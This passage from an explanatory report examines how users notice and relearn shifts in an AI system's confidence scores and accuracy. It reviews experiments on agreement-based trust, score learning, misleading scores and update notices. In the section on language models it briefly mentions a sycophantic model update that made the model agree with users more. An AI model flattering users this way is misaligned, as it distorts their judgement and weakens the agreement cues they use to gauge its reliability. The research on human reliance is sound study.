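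Slow drift takes longer to detect than a sudden drop, but it does less damage in the meantime. Suppose the bookkeeper accepts 40 answers scored at 90% every week and later learns whether ten of them were right. If accuracy drops to 70% overnight, a CUSUM rule with a threshold of 1,000 to 1 raises the alarm after about four and a half weeks, when she has lost around $3.60. If accuracy instead falls by two points a week until it reaches 70%, the average evidence reaches the threshold early in the twelfth week, about six weeks after accepting those answers stopped being profitable. Over those six weeks she loses around $3.30, nearly as much as after the sudden drop.

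## Whether people notice a shift when outcomes are not shown

A user can't count mistakes if she never learns which answers were wrong. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) gives college admissions and long-term investments as examples of decisions where it can take a long time to learn whether a model was right. Sometimes the decision itself makes the outcome impossible to observe. For example, a college that rejects an applicant never finds out how she would have done there. The bookkeeper may hear about a wrong category only if the tax office audits a client.

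Even if she isn't shown outcomes, she may notice that the receipts look unfamiliar, that the system's answers conflict with her own judgement, or that the spread of its scores has changed, for example because there are fewer 90s. The main experiments on unfamiliar cases and conflicting answers measured how far people trust or follow an AI, not what accuracy they expect at each confidence score, so they provide indirect evidence about outdated readings of the scores.

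### What each cue can reveal

Which cue helps depends on what has changed.

| Change | Do cases look unfamiliar? | Do more answers clash with the user's judgement? | Does the spread of scores change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant clients arrive | Yes | Only if she can categorise restaurant receipts herself | Often |
| An illness becomes rarer | No | Only if the doctor can spot false alarms | Yes, high risk scores become rarer |
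| The tax office changes a rule | No | Only if she knows the new rule | No |
| The developers silently update the model | No | Only if she can spot the new mistakes | Sometimes |

The changed tax rule is the hardest to notice. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a textbook chapter on machine learning, gives an extreme version in which the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped but the pictures stay the same. Nobody could detect the swap from the pictures alone. A bookkeeper who hasn't heard about the new tax rule will likewise agree with the wrong answers.

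When an illness becomes rarer, every patient still looks like patients the doctor has seen before, but the spread of scores changes. In the earlier example, 8% of ill people and 0.5% of healthy people get a risk score of 80%. Twenty in a thousand patients therefore get that score at the hospital, but fewer than nine in a thousand at the clinic. If only the base rate has changed, this is enough to work out the new one without a single diagnosis. Let *s* be the share of all patients who get the score and π the base rate. Then

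*s* = 0.08π + 0.005(1 − π), so π = (*s* − 0.005) / 0.075.

At the clinic *s* is 0.00875, which gives a base rate of 5%. But among a thousand patients, the number with that score could easily be six or twelve by chance, which would make the estimate about 1% or 9%. A program could estimate the base rate more accurately by using all the scores. A doctor with only a vague sense that high scores have become rarer can't do this calculation.

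She may also wrongly conclude that the model has adjusted to a clinic with fewer ill patients, because its scores are lower there, as she would expect. But the average score has not fallen enough, and each patient's score is still too high. Scores can even rise while the death rate falls, as EuroSCORE's did.

A change in the spread of scores is just as ambiguous after an update. If developers fix an overconfident system and its scores drop, the bookkeeper could easily think the system has become less accurate.

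### Agreement as a substitute for accuracy

Lu and Yin suspected that people who see no outcomes treat their own confident judgements as correct and rate a model by how often it agrees with those judgements. They tested this with predictions about speed dating. Participants read 22 facts about a person and their date, such as their ages and how attractive the person found the date. They predicted whether the person wanted to meet the date again, saw a model's prediction, and could then change their own. The model gave no confidence scores.

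The first experiment varied how often a model agreed with people but kept its accuracy at 70%. The researchers used a pilot study with 315 people to choose 20 cases on which people felt sure and at least 80% gave the same answer. The majority's answer was right in 14 of them. One group of participants saw a model that always gave the majority's answer. A second group saw a model that gave the majority's answer in only eight cases. In the other twelve, it avoided all six of the majority's mistakes but made six of its own. A third group saw a model that agreed with the majority in 14 cases.

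All 301 participants then worked on the same ten cases, chosen because people felt unsure about them. The model's predictions were identical for everyone, and nobody received feedback at any point. Participants followed the model more if it had agreed with them more on the first twenty cases. When their first answer differed from the model's, those in the high-agreement group switched to its answer more often than those in the low-agreement group, by 0.49 standard deviations. The high-agreement group relied more on the model both when it was right and when it was wrong. They also believed it was more accurate, although all three models had been right equally often.

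In the second experiment, Lu and Yin told 466 new participants, after the first twenty cases, that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. Participants relied on the model more when they were told 80%, and how often they had agreed with it no longer had a significant overall effect. Among those told 80%, people who had often disagreed with the model seemed to follow it slightly more, perhaps because they had begun to doubt themselves, but that difference could have been due to chance.

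So people who saw a single accuracy figure relied on it instead of on how often the model agreed with them. That helps them as long as the figure is current. In this experiment, the model again gave everyone the same predictions on the last ten cases, so its accuracy on them can't have been both 50% and 80%. At least one group was relying on a figure that no longer matched the model's accuracy, and because people felt unsure about these cases, they had little chance of noticing. A bookkeeper who knows from months of experience that her system is 90% accurate could similarly dismiss a growing number of disagreements that should make her suspicious.

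A third experiment, with 402 people, varied how sure participants felt when they agreed or disagreed with the model. Disagreements on cases they felt sure about lowered their reliance on the model if they had also felt sure about most of the cases where they agreed with it, but made no difference if they had mostly felt unsure about those cases. Lu and Yin see a risk that people who feel they lack expertise won't be alarmed enough when a model contradicts them on something they feel sure about.

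This result is less secure than the others. The groups differed in how often they agreed with the model, so the researchers analysed only the 308 people who agreed with it on at most eight of the twelve cases. Selecting people by how they behaved during the experiment can make groups differ in other ways, even if the original assignment was random.

### When agreement misleads

How well agreement tracks accuracy depends on how good the user is. Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether an expense is tax-deductible. Suppose the user is right with probability *a* and the system with probability *c*, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

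P(agree) = *ac* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*).

If the system's accuracy falls, agreement falls by 2*a* − 1 times as much, so someone who is always right sees the whole drop and someone who guesses sees none of it. The table shows the effect of a fall in the system's accuracy from 90% to 70%. The last column gives the average number of cases that an ideal observer who knew both agreement rates in advance would need for evidence of 1,000 to 1 in favour of a change.

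| User's own accuracy | Agreement before | Agreement after | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 70% | 45 |
| 95% | 86% | 68% | 66 |
| 80% | 74% | 62% | 200 |
| 70% | 66% | 58% | 500 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | can't be detected |

A user who is right 95% of the time therefore loses fairly little by comparing the AI's answers with their own instead of waiting for outcomes. A user who is right 70% of the time needs about eleven times as many cases to notice a shift as someone with perfect knowledge.

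She also needs her own answer for each of those cases. Lu and Yin required their participants to give one before seeing the model's prediction. The bookkeeper accepts answers scored at 90% without opening the receipt, so she has nothing to compare them with. To use agreement as a check, she would have to sort some of those receipts herself, which would take time the system was supposed to save.

The assumption that her mistakes and the system's are independent is also generous. Suppose she judges a hundred expenses and gets 20 wrong. The old system gets ten wrong, none of them among her 20, so the two disagree on 30 expenses and agree on 70. After an update, the system still gets those ten wrong and also makes all 20 of her mistakes, so they disagree on only ten. The system's accuracy has fallen from 90% to 70%, but its agreement with her has risen from 70% to 90%. If she judges the system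 by agreement, she will trust it more after the update.

People make this mistake with human advisers too. According to research that Lu and Yin review, agreement is a reliable guide to an adviser's quality when the two people judge independently, but people also put more trust in advisers who merely share their biases. A doctor who moves with the risk model from the hospital to the clinic may find its false alarms convincing if she is used to a place where one patient in five is ill.

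### Judging an AI beyond one's own expertise

Users can often judge some of an AI's answers but not others. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) studied how people behave in this situation in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*. They changed the AI's accuracy partway through, so their experiment is closer to a silent change than Lu and Yin's.

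Three hundred people judged whether a simulated AI had named pictures correctly. Half saw shapes and half saw animals. Some pictures were familiar, such as rectangles or cats, so participants could tell whether the AI was right. Others were shapes invented for the study, with names like "Pyrangle", or obscure animals such as the markhor, a wild goat. The AI's accuracy was high in the first phase, low in the second and high again in the third. Participants never received feedback. The researchers recorded whether participants agreed with each answer and measured their trust in the AI after each phase.

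When the AI started getting familiar pictures wrong, participants noticed without being shown any outcomes. They also relied on it less for unfamiliar pictures, which they couldn't judge themselves. The mistakes were obvious, though. Calling an octopus a snake is much easier to spot than putting a printer cartridge in a plausible but wrong tax category.

Carrying a judgement over like this works only if the AI's accuracy is similar in both areas, as Pareek and colleagues point out. The bookkeeper's system is right on 95% of the shop receipts that it scores at 90%, but on only 65% of the restaurant receipts with that score. If she can check only the shop receipts, she will expect 95% on both, which is 30 points too high for restaurants. If an update improved the answers on shop receipts but made those on restaurant receipts worse, she would trust both more.

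Trust did not fully recover when the AI's accuracy did. Before the third phase, some participants saw an apology from the AI, a denial of responsibility, a promise to do better, or an announcement that its model had been updated. The AI was equally accurate for every group, but trust rose above its original level after the update message. An apology was the next most effective, and a denial was less effective than no message at all. When people can't check many of the answers themselves, what a company tells them about an update can evidently affect their trust independently of how well the new model performs.

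### Whether unfamiliar cases make people more careful

Experiments haven't consistently found that people trust a system less when it handles new kinds of cases. The bookkeeper may therefore not become more cautious when restaurant receipts arrive, even though they look different from shop receipts.

*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) compared how people use an AI on cases like those in its training data and on cases unlike them. The randomised experiments used two datasets on whether defendants would reoffend and one for guessing people's professions from short biographies. Researchers can create a shift by, for example, training a model on older defendants and testing it on younger ones.

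In the reoffending tasks, people agreed with the AI less often on the shifted cases and were less likely to accept its wrong predictions there. People with AI help tended to do worse than the AI alone on familiar cases, but they occasionally did slightly better on shifted ones, partly because the AI itself did worse there. In the profession task, where people probably had better intuitions, they instead agreed with the AI more often on the shifted cases.

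Even the results on reoffending don't prove that participants recognised the shift. A younger defendant doesn't look unusual to someone who doesn't know which defendants the model was trained on. Participants may have disagreed with the model more often because more of its predictions seemed wrong to them. If so, they were again comparing the predictions with their own judgement, which would fail to reveal a shift in the same circumstances.

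Liu and colleagues also let some participants change the facts of a case and watch how the AI's prediction changed, which could have helped them notice when the model was unreliable. People found the AI's help more useful with these interactive explanations, but their decisions didn't improve. In the reoffending tasks, they were more likely to fixate on age and race, and they made more mistakes when they disagreed with the AI.

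Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop!*, studied how much people rely on a model when the mix of inputs changes. According to *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), they found that people relied on the model more on cases unlike its training data, even though it performed worse on them. This matches Liu and colleagues' results on the profession task but contradicts their results on the reoffending tasks.

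One possible reason is that unfamiliar cases are harder for the user too. In a thesis on AI support for high-stakes decisions, Zhang ran experiments with lay users and found that people are especially prone to rely too much on an AI when a decision is difficult or after repeated interactions with the AI. The second finding is worrying for someone who has used a system for months.

People can be right to rely more on an AI where it is less accurate, because they may be less accurate there too. By the rule from Bansal and colleagues, a bookkeeper who is always right on shop receipts should accept the AI's answer only if it is at least 80% likely to be right, so she should reject one that is only 75% likely to be. Suppose she is right on only 80% of restaurant receipts. If the rule's other terms stay the same, her threshold falls to 60%, and she should accept an answer that is 65% likely to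 be right, because her own accuracy has fallen by 20 points and the AI's by only ten. To tell whether people rely too much on the AI in unfamiliar cases, researchers have to compare its accuracy with what people would achieve alone, and also count the effort it saves them.

People do seem to react when a system marks a case as unusual. In a user study of health predictions, *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) found that people trusted results less when they came with a low score for how well the input matched the model's training data.

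### Professionals and language models

Lu and Yin recruited laypeople online for one kind of task, and they warn against assuming that experts would behave the same way when the stakes are much higher, as when doctors use a model. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) describe over-reliance on automated recommendations as a critical challenge in healthcare, law and public administration, but note that little research has examined it in modern AI-driven workplaces.

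Professionals may notice more because their own accuracy is usually higher. In the table above, a rise in accuracy from 70% to 95% cuts the number of cases needed from 500 to 66. But this advantage disappears if they read the AI's answer before forming their own, or if they trained on the same kind of cases as the model and make similar mistakes.

Users of language models are less able to rely on their own judgement when they ask about things they don't know. An experiment by Steyvers and colleagues showed that people who have only a model's explanation to go on are poor at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Users also ask the same model about many subjects, so they have many chances to carry trust from a subject they know to one they don't. That trust could be misplaced, because the models Kale tested were much better calibrated on English trivia, where many users could check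 the answers, than on local Marathi news.

A change to a language model can also directly increase how much it agrees with users, as the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 did. If Lu and Yin's results carry over to chatbots, people with no other information would have relied on the new version more because it agreed with them more. Still, some expert testers sensed before the release that something was off, using only their experience of how the model normally answered and no series of known outcomes.

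## How people relearn the score, and how fast

Users who suspect that a system has changed still have to learn what its scores mean now. No published experiment seems to have measured how fast they do this. Researchers would have to let people learn an AI's confidence scores, permanently change the accuracy behind those scores without telling anyone, and then track how accurate people expect the AI to be at each score. Some experiments followed beginners as they learned scores whose meaning never changed. Others changed an AI's accuracy or the kinds of cases it got wrong partway through, but not what a confidence score meant. The closest experiment made the scores misleading for a few answers and then reliable again.

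### Learning the scores from scratch

People can learn roughly what an AI's scores mean within a few dozen answers if they see every outcome. In the coloured-dots experiment, Li and Steyvers randomly assigned each participant to one of four simulated AIs for 50 trials and paid them a cent for every correct judgement. All four AIs were right half the time and differed only in their scores.

| AI | Typical score when right | Typical score when wrong | Correct judgements, first ten trials | Correct judgements, last ten trials |
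|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70% | 30% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 90% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 10% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 30% | 70% | 42% | 69% |

People learned to require a higher score before accepting the overconfident AI's answers. They accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten trials, but only 19% in the last ten. In those last ten trials they also accepted 92% of its right answers, so they had not come to distrust it across the board.

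The reversed AI, whose high scores went with wrong answers, was much harder to learn. Li and Steyvers counted people as non-learners if they judged no more than 60% of the last twenty answers correctly. Non-learners made up 44% of the people who worked with the reversed AI, compared with less than 15% of those who worked with the others. By the end, the non-learners had more or less stopped using the score, but they hadn't learned to read it in reverse. Few real updates will reverse a scale, but the result suggests that people cope better with an update that makes all scores too high than with one that changes which answers get the high scores.

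The task was also easier than most real ones, because the scores of right and wrong answers barely overlapped. Even the "standard" AI wasn't calibrated in the usual sense, since the way Li and Steyvers generated its scores meant that an answer scored at 60% was right about 96% of the time. Someone who knew the accuracy at every score could have judged 97% of its answers correctly, compared with 76% for the bookkeeper's system before the change. People take longer to learn from outcomes as noisy as the bookkeeper's.

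### How one outcome changes the whole mapping

Li and Steyvers fitted a model that describes a person's learned mapping with two numbers:

log-odds of the expected accuracy = *b* + *w* × log-odds of the score.

Baseline trust, *b*, raises or lowers the expected accuracy at every score. Sensitivity, *w*, determines how much a higher score raises that expectation. Someone who takes scores at face value has *b* = 0 and *w* = 1. The participants started at about *b* = 0.6 and *w* = 0.7, so they took high scores almost at face value, expecting 89% accuracy at a score of 90%, but expected accuracy well above the score when it was low, such as 65% at a score of 50%.

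After each answer, the model compares the outcome with the expectation. The outcome counts as 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and the prediction error is the outcome minus the expected accuracy. Both numbers then move in proportion to that error:

new *b* = old *b* + α_b × prediction error

new *w* = old *w* + α_w × prediction error × log-odds of the score.

The learning rates α_b and α_w determine how far one outcome moves baseline trust and sensitivity, respectively, and they can differ between right and wrong answers. With the overconfident AI, the rates after a wrong answer were 0.46 for baseline trust and only 0.05 for sensitivity. After a right answer, they were 0.29 for baseline trust and 0.55 for sensitivity. People thus reacted to a confident mistake mainly by trusting the AI less in general.

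By the fiftieth trial, *w* had risen to between 2.7 and 2.9 for the standard, overconfident and underconfident AIs. But baseline trust ended at 0.27 for the standard AI, −1.9 for the overconfident one and 2.5 for the underconfident one. So at a score of 60%, people who had learned the standard AI expected about 80% accuracy, while those who had learned the overconfident one expected about 32%.

Suppose someone has learned to read the standard AI's scores and then, without being told, gets the overconfident AI instead. Nobody has tested this, but we can extrapolate roughly from the model by starting at *b* = 0.27 and *w* = 2.8 and applying the learning rates for the overconfident AI's mistakes. The user sees an answer scored at 60% and expects it to be right with probability 0.80. It is wrong, so the prediction error is −0.80. Baseline trust falls by 0.46 × 0.80 = 0.37, to −0.10. Sensitivity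 falls by only 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.41 = 0.016, because 0.41 is the log-odds of 60%. The next time she sees a score of 60%, she expects the answer to be right with probability 0.74.

If the next answers with that score are also wrong, her expectation falls to 66% after the second mistake, then to 59%, 52% and 46% after the next three. After eight mistakes it is about 33%, close to the expectation of people who had only ever used the overconfident AI. That many mistakes in a row is realistic after a switch to that AI, because its answers at 60% confidence were almost always wrong.

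Those five mistakes would also change what she expects at scores she hasn't seen in the meantime:

| Score | Expected accuracy before | Expected accuracy after five mistakes at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57% | 22% |
| 60% | 80% | 46% |
| 70% | 93% | 74% |
| 80% | 98% | 93% |
| 90% | 99.8% | 99.1% |

Applying what she learns from one score to the others helps a user when an update has shifted the whole scale, because she doesn't have to relearn each score separately. If only some scores have changed, it leads her to misjudge the rest. In the bookkeeper example, answers scored at 50% were as accurate after the silent update as before, but a user who generalized like this would trust them less because of mistakes made at 90%.

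The extrapolation shouldn't be taken further than that, because the learning rates belong to beginners working with one particular AI. In the bookkeeper's case, they imply that a user who saw only answers scored at 90%, of which 70% were right, would end up expecting about 91% accuracy, which is absurd. At that score, a right answer raises the expected log-odds by 2.9 × (1 − *v*), where *v* is the expected accuracy, and a wrong answer lowers them by 0.70 × *v*, so the two effects balance when *v* is about 91%. The rates suited an AI whose 90% answers were practically never wrong. People would presumably adjust their rates to a different system, but that would take time too, and the model doesn't describe it.

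Li and Steyvers also fitted the model to yes-or-no judgements, not stated probabilities, so an "expectation of 80%" means that a person accepts such answers 80% of the time. The model predicted 75% of the judgements.

Older research gives some support to the idea that people adjust a whole curve. In *Learning in a changing environment* (2010), Speekenbrink and Shanks had people predict outcomes from several cues while the relation between cues and outcomes changed. They tested whether people learn a general rule linking cues to outcomes or predict whatever happened in the most similar cases they remember. The first two experiments fitted both explanations, but a third, designed to separate them, gave more support to the general rule. Participants also had good insight into what they had learned, so asking users what they currently expect from a score may be useful.

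### Five misleading scores

The betting experiment by Dhuliawala and colleagues changed what high scores meant partway through, but only for five answers. The questions were about invented facts, so participants couldn't know or look up the answers. For the first ten, the simulated system was right about 70% of the time. It gave right answers scores between 45% and 85% and wrong ones scores between 20% and 55%, so every answer scored above 55% was right. The next five answers were all wrong, with scores between 70% and 100%. The 45 after that followed the original pattern.

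The five answers had a lasting effect. People who saw them bet an average of 5 cents per answer, compared with 7 cents in the group that saw only normal answers. They also bet on the right side less often, 78% of the time instead of 89%. They bet 1.4 cents less after the five answers than they had before, so the gap between the groups wasn't just due to more cautious people ending up in one of them.

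After the system recovered in this experiment, users' outdated distrust cost them 1.2 cents per answer, or 54 cents over the last 45 answers. The five wrong answers themselves could have cost a participant at most 50 cents.

Participants could see evidence that the system had recovered. About 24 of the last 45 answers had scores above 55%, and all of those were right. If a participant suspected that such answers were now right only 70% of the time, nine right ones in a row would favour a full recovery over that possibility by about 25 to 1. Some caution was still reasonable, because someone who has watched a system go wrong for no visible reason might well expect it to happen again.

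In a further experiment, Dhuliawala and colleagues varied the number of misleading answers.

| Wrong answers with high scores | Earnings per answer afterwards | Average bet up to the 40th answer | Average bet after the 40th | Bets on the right side up to the 40th | Bets on the right side after the 40th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3 cents | 6.6 cents | 6.8 cents | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 4.8 cents | 6.2 cents | 6.4 cents | 87% | 88% |
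| 3 | 5.0 cents | 5.9 cents | 5.9 cents | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 4.0 cents | 5.4 cents | 5.3 cents | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 3.7 cents | 5.5 cents | 5.5 cents | 80% | 86% |
| 9 | 2.9 cents | 5.6 cents | 5.8 cents | 72% | 84% |

The drop in bets after a single misleading answer could have been due to chance. After three or more, the drop was clear, but it levelled off at five. People's judgement of which answers were right kept getting worse as the number of misleading answers rose. After nine, they initially bet on the wrong side 28% of the time, perhaps because some had learned to associate high scores with wrong answers.

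That judgement later improved a lot, but the bets hardly changed. People seem to have relearned which scores went with right answers sooner than they regained the confidence to bet on them. The bookkeeper can only accept an answer or do the receipt herself, so similar caution would raise the score she requires before accepting one. She might know that the 90% answers are good again and still open the receipts for a while.

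Distrust also spread from one subject to another. Dhuliawala and colleagues mixed trivia with maths questions and made the scores misleading for only one subject. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on the questions with misleading scores and by 0.53 cents on the others, so more than half of the distrust carried over. That is less than if people had a single level of trust for all subjects, but more than if they judged each subject separately.

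This spillover helps only if the problem affects both subjects. The same was true of the trust that people carried over from familiar pictures to unfamiliar ones. If the problem affected only restaurant receipts, the bookkeeper would give up 3 cents each time she rejected a 90% answer on a shop receipt.

### When the mistakes move

Users can also learn an AI's weak spots without any score, by seeing which cases it gets wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* reports what happened when an update moved those weak spots. People recruited online played a game in which an AI called Marvin labelled objects on an assembly line as defective or not. The correct labels were random, so players couldn't learn to do the task themselves, but they could learn which objects Marvin got wrong, for example all the blue squares.

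As with the bookkeeper, players earned 4 cents for accepting a right answer, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing for working out the label with a perfect but costly tool. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so players who accepted every answer would earn nothing on average. They could make money only by learning when Marvin was likely to be wrong.

After 75 of the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For one group, the pattern of mistakes stayed the same. For another, it shrank, say from all blue squares to only the small ones, so no new mistakes appeared. For a third, it changed, and Marvin began to fail on objects it used to get right. Players did better after the update that added no new mistakes. The third group did worse than players whose Marvin had never improved. Their scores dropped after the update, then levelled off again as they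 learned the new pattern.

An example with a hundred objects shows why the drop was so hard to make up for. A player who knows the old pattern perfectly accepts 80 right answers and earns 320 cents. Suppose Marvin now gets the old problem cases right but fails on 15 others. If she keeps her old rule, she accepts 65 right answers and 15 wrong ones, and earns 260 − 240 = 20 cents. Once she has learned the new pattern, she accepts 85 right answers and earns 340 cents.

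Compared with before the update, she loses 3 cents on every object she handles by the old rule and gains 0.2 cents on every object she handles by the new one, so she needs fifteen gains to recover one loss. With 75 rounds left, she would have to relearn the pattern within about five objects to break even. In a real job with thousands of cases, the benefits of the more accurate system would eventually outweigh the losses, provided that the next update didn't again change where the system makes mistakes.

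Relearning should be easier in this game than with a confidence score. If Marvin used to fail only on blue squares, a single mistake on a red circle proves that something has changed. But a user who sees one wrong answer with a score of 90% can't tell whether the score has changed meaning, because one in ten such answers was always wrong.

### When accuracy rises or falls midway

A chess experiment shows how people respond in the first few decisions after an AI's accuracy drops sharply. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed data that Chong and colleagues had collected from 100 people. In each of thirty trials, participants chose a move, saw an AI's suggestion and made a final choice. For one group, the AI's accuracy fell from 80% to 20% after the twentieth trial.

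In the ten trials before the drop, 70% of this group's final moves were good. That fell to 21% in the next five trials, about what people would achieve by copying every suggestion, and rose to 33% in the last five. The moves people chose before seeing the suggestion didn't get worse in the same way, so the harm came from the advice.

When an AI's accuracy falls from 80% to 20%, an ideal observer who sees each outcome needs only about four of them to favour a change by 20 to 1. The players were slower. Only 8.3% of the 48 people included in one of Liu's calculations got back to at least 90% of their earlier performance, but this figure can make them look slower than they were, because they had reached that earlier level with the help of an AI that was right 80% of the time. A player who noticed the change at once and ignored every later suggestion would have had only her own skill at chess,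 which may have been well below that level. The improvement from 21% to 33% is a better sign of adaptation than the share who fully recovered.

Research on automation has looked at smaller changes, and its findings depend on whether researchers ask people how much they trust an automated aid or watch what they do. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025) describes an experiment in which an aid became either more or less reliable over several blocks of trials, and participants got immediate feedback on their performance. Trust fell in both groups, even the one whose aid was improving. Performance followed the aid's reliability, especially in the group whose aid got worse.

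This result shows that general trust can move in the opposite direction to reliability even when people get feedback. A company that asked its users how much they trusted a repaired system could easily conclude that the repair had failed. The result doesn't prove that people had tracked the change without realising it, because the performance of anyone who goes along with an aid will improve or worsen with the aid.

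Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, compare judging how often an aid is right to the problem facing an operator who watches for suspicious ships and must decide whether to believe an alert. Operators are more likely to accept advice they judge reliable, so when that judgement changes slowly, their behaviour does too. In one experiment the paper drew on, an aid's accuracy rose from 60% to 75% at the start of the sixth block. People's judgements don't catch up with such changes immediately, and can't be expected to, because even an ideal observer would need about 60 outcomes before the evidence for that improvement reached 20 to 1.

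### Why some changes take longer to learn

The participants in these experiments had known their AI for minutes, while the bookkeeper has known hers for months. How much that should matter depends on what she does with her old experience. Biswas and colleagues use a standard formula for someone who assumes that an AI's accuracy never changes. If she starts out expecting accuracy *p*₀, and holds that view as firmly as if it rested on *S* earlier outcomes, then after *c* right and *f* wrong answers she should expect

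(*S* × *p*₀ + *c*) / (*S* + *c* + *f*).

Someone whose expected accuracy would fall from 80% to 73% after a single mistake behaves as if *S* were 10. Suppose the accuracy of the bookkeeper's 90% answers falls to 70%. Her expectation reaches 80%, her threshold for accepting answers, after about 10 outcomes if *S* = 10 and about 200 if *S* = 200. In general, a user who averages all her experience needs as many new outcomes as old ones to move her expectation halfway to the new accuracy. Long experience therefore makes her expectation more accurate while the system stays the same, but it also makes her slower to adjust when the system changes.

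People don't follow the formula smoothly. In *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people each worked through thirty grammar, travel-planning and picture questions with an AI. After each answer, they learned whether the AI had been right and then estimated how likely it was to be right in future. They left their estimate unchanged in 67% of cases. The average response was about half as strong as it should have been under the formula, but about 95% as strong when counting only the estimates that changed.

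So apparently slow learning may partly be a mixture of no visible reaction and a nearly full one. People were more likely to change their number when an outcome was further from what they expected. Those who never changed it had seen outcomes just as surprising, on average, as everyone else had. By the end of a task, their numbers were still 30 percentage points away from the AI's actual accuracy, the same as at the start, while the others' had gone from 31 points away to 21. Biswas and colleagues caution that an unchanged number doesn't prove that a person's belief stayed the same. People may have rounded, or not bothered to move the slider for a small adjustment.

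This pattern fits the stepwise estimates in some of the ring-drawing experiments. But stating an estimate is different from making a decision, and the bookkeeper could start opening a few more receipts well before she would call the system less accurate.

People also relearn much more slowly when outcomes are noisy. *Neural encoding of task-dependent errors during adaptive learning* compares two versions of a task in which people had to infer a hidden state that sometimes changed. In the unstable version, they switched their choice after almost every error and learned the new state quickly. In the noisy version, where errors often occurred without any change in the state, they ignored many errors and learned the new state slowly. Ignoring errors was sensible there, because reacting to every chance error would have meant repeatedly abandoning a correct belief.

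This probably explains much of the difference in speed between the AI experiments. In the betting game, answers with high scores had never been wrong before, so people noticed a confident mistake. Right answers carried less information, and people needed a run of them to regain their trust. The bookkeeper is used to occasional mistakes at 90%, so she has good reason to dismiss the first ones after a silent update, though she will lose money while she does.

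Whether the change is sudden or gradual may matter less. Speekenbrink and Shanks found that people responded to both kinds of change in how cues related to outcomes, with no sign that they adapted in qualitatively different ways. This seems to conflict with the experiments on beams from a star, perhaps because the instructions in those experiments told people what kind of change to expect.

The direction of the change matters partly because it affects which outcomes people see. In *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, Konstantinidis, Harman and Gonzalez (2022) had people choose repeatedly between options that became more or less rewarding over time, and found that how well people adapted depended strongly on the direction. The experiments also varied whether people saw the results of all the options or had only partial information. With partial information, someone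 who stops choosing an option no longer finds out whether it has improved.

Users of an AI can get stuck in the same way. In Marvin's game, users who worked out the label themselves earned nothing whether Marvin was right or wrong, so they couldn't tell from the reward whether his answer would have been worth accepting.

The bookkeeper is in the opposite position. When she sorts a receipt by hand, she can compare her category with the system's, and since she is always right, she learns whether the system was right too. She could therefore discover a repair within weeks, as long as she keeps looking at the answers she rejects. She might not notice a decline until an audit, because it affects answers she accepts without checking. In the experiments by Li and Steyvers and by Dhuliawala and colleagues, people saw the outcome of every answer, so neither problem could arise.

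The order of an AI's right and wrong answers can affect trust even when the number of mistakes is the same. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025), 364 people looked at 14 images that an AI had classified for military security or for social media moderation. Except in a control group, the AI made one mistake, which came first, last or at a random point. Trust depended on how serious the mistake was and when it came, although one mistake in 14 answers is weak evidence about the AI's accuracy wherever it falls. Freel and colleagues warn that a company could influence trust by arranging for a session to end well.

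None of these learning speeds apply if people never see the outcomes. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people twenty logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle, saw an AI's suggestion labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could then revise their answer. The label matched the suggestion's accuracy in eight puzzles, with high confidence for a right answer or low for a wrong one. It was reversed in seven and medium in five.

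If participants had known the outcomes, they would have learned that a high or low confidence label was barely better than chance at showing whether the AI was right. Instead, they tended to follow suggestions labelled high and reject those labelled low. Seeing the AI's suggestion raised their accuracy by 20 percentage points when the label matched whether the suggestion was correct, but by only 2 points when it didn't.

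## Which signals tell users that the score has changed

Users could relearn what a score means sooner if they had more evidence than a string of mistakes. Developers can announce an update, show how accurate recent answers have been at each score, pass on alarms from a monitoring program, flag unusual cases, or explain how the new version differs. Researchers have tested several of these signals, though apparently never on confidence scores that changed meaning partway through. Their results show how people respond to such information, but not how fast it would correct an outdated reading.

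A signal can make users accept fewer answers without helping them pick the right ones. After the restaurant receipts arrived, the bookkeeper had 120 receipts scored at 90%, and the system was right on 38 of the 40 from shops but only 52 of the 80 from restaurants. If she accepts all 120 answers, she loses 120 cents. If a signal makes her distrust every answer and do all the receipts by hand, she neither gains nor loses money. If it makes her distrust only the restaurant answers, she accepts 38 right answers and two wrong ones, and gains 120 cents. Both signals make her rely on the system less, but only the second improves her discrimination, meaning her ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

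If an update makes all answers scored at 90% equally unreliable, a user has no basis for accepting some and rejecting others, so the best she can do is reject them all.

### A notice that the model has changed

Developers can send a notice on the day of an update because it requires no accuracy data. The bookkeeper learns from the notice when the model changed, but not whether 90% now means more than before, less, or the same.

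The date lets her give less weight to older outcomes and so relearn the score faster. But if she treats her old experience as worth only ten outcomes and the update changed nothing, two mistakes in a row would lower her expectation from 90% to 75%, and she would start rejecting answers that are still right nine times in ten.

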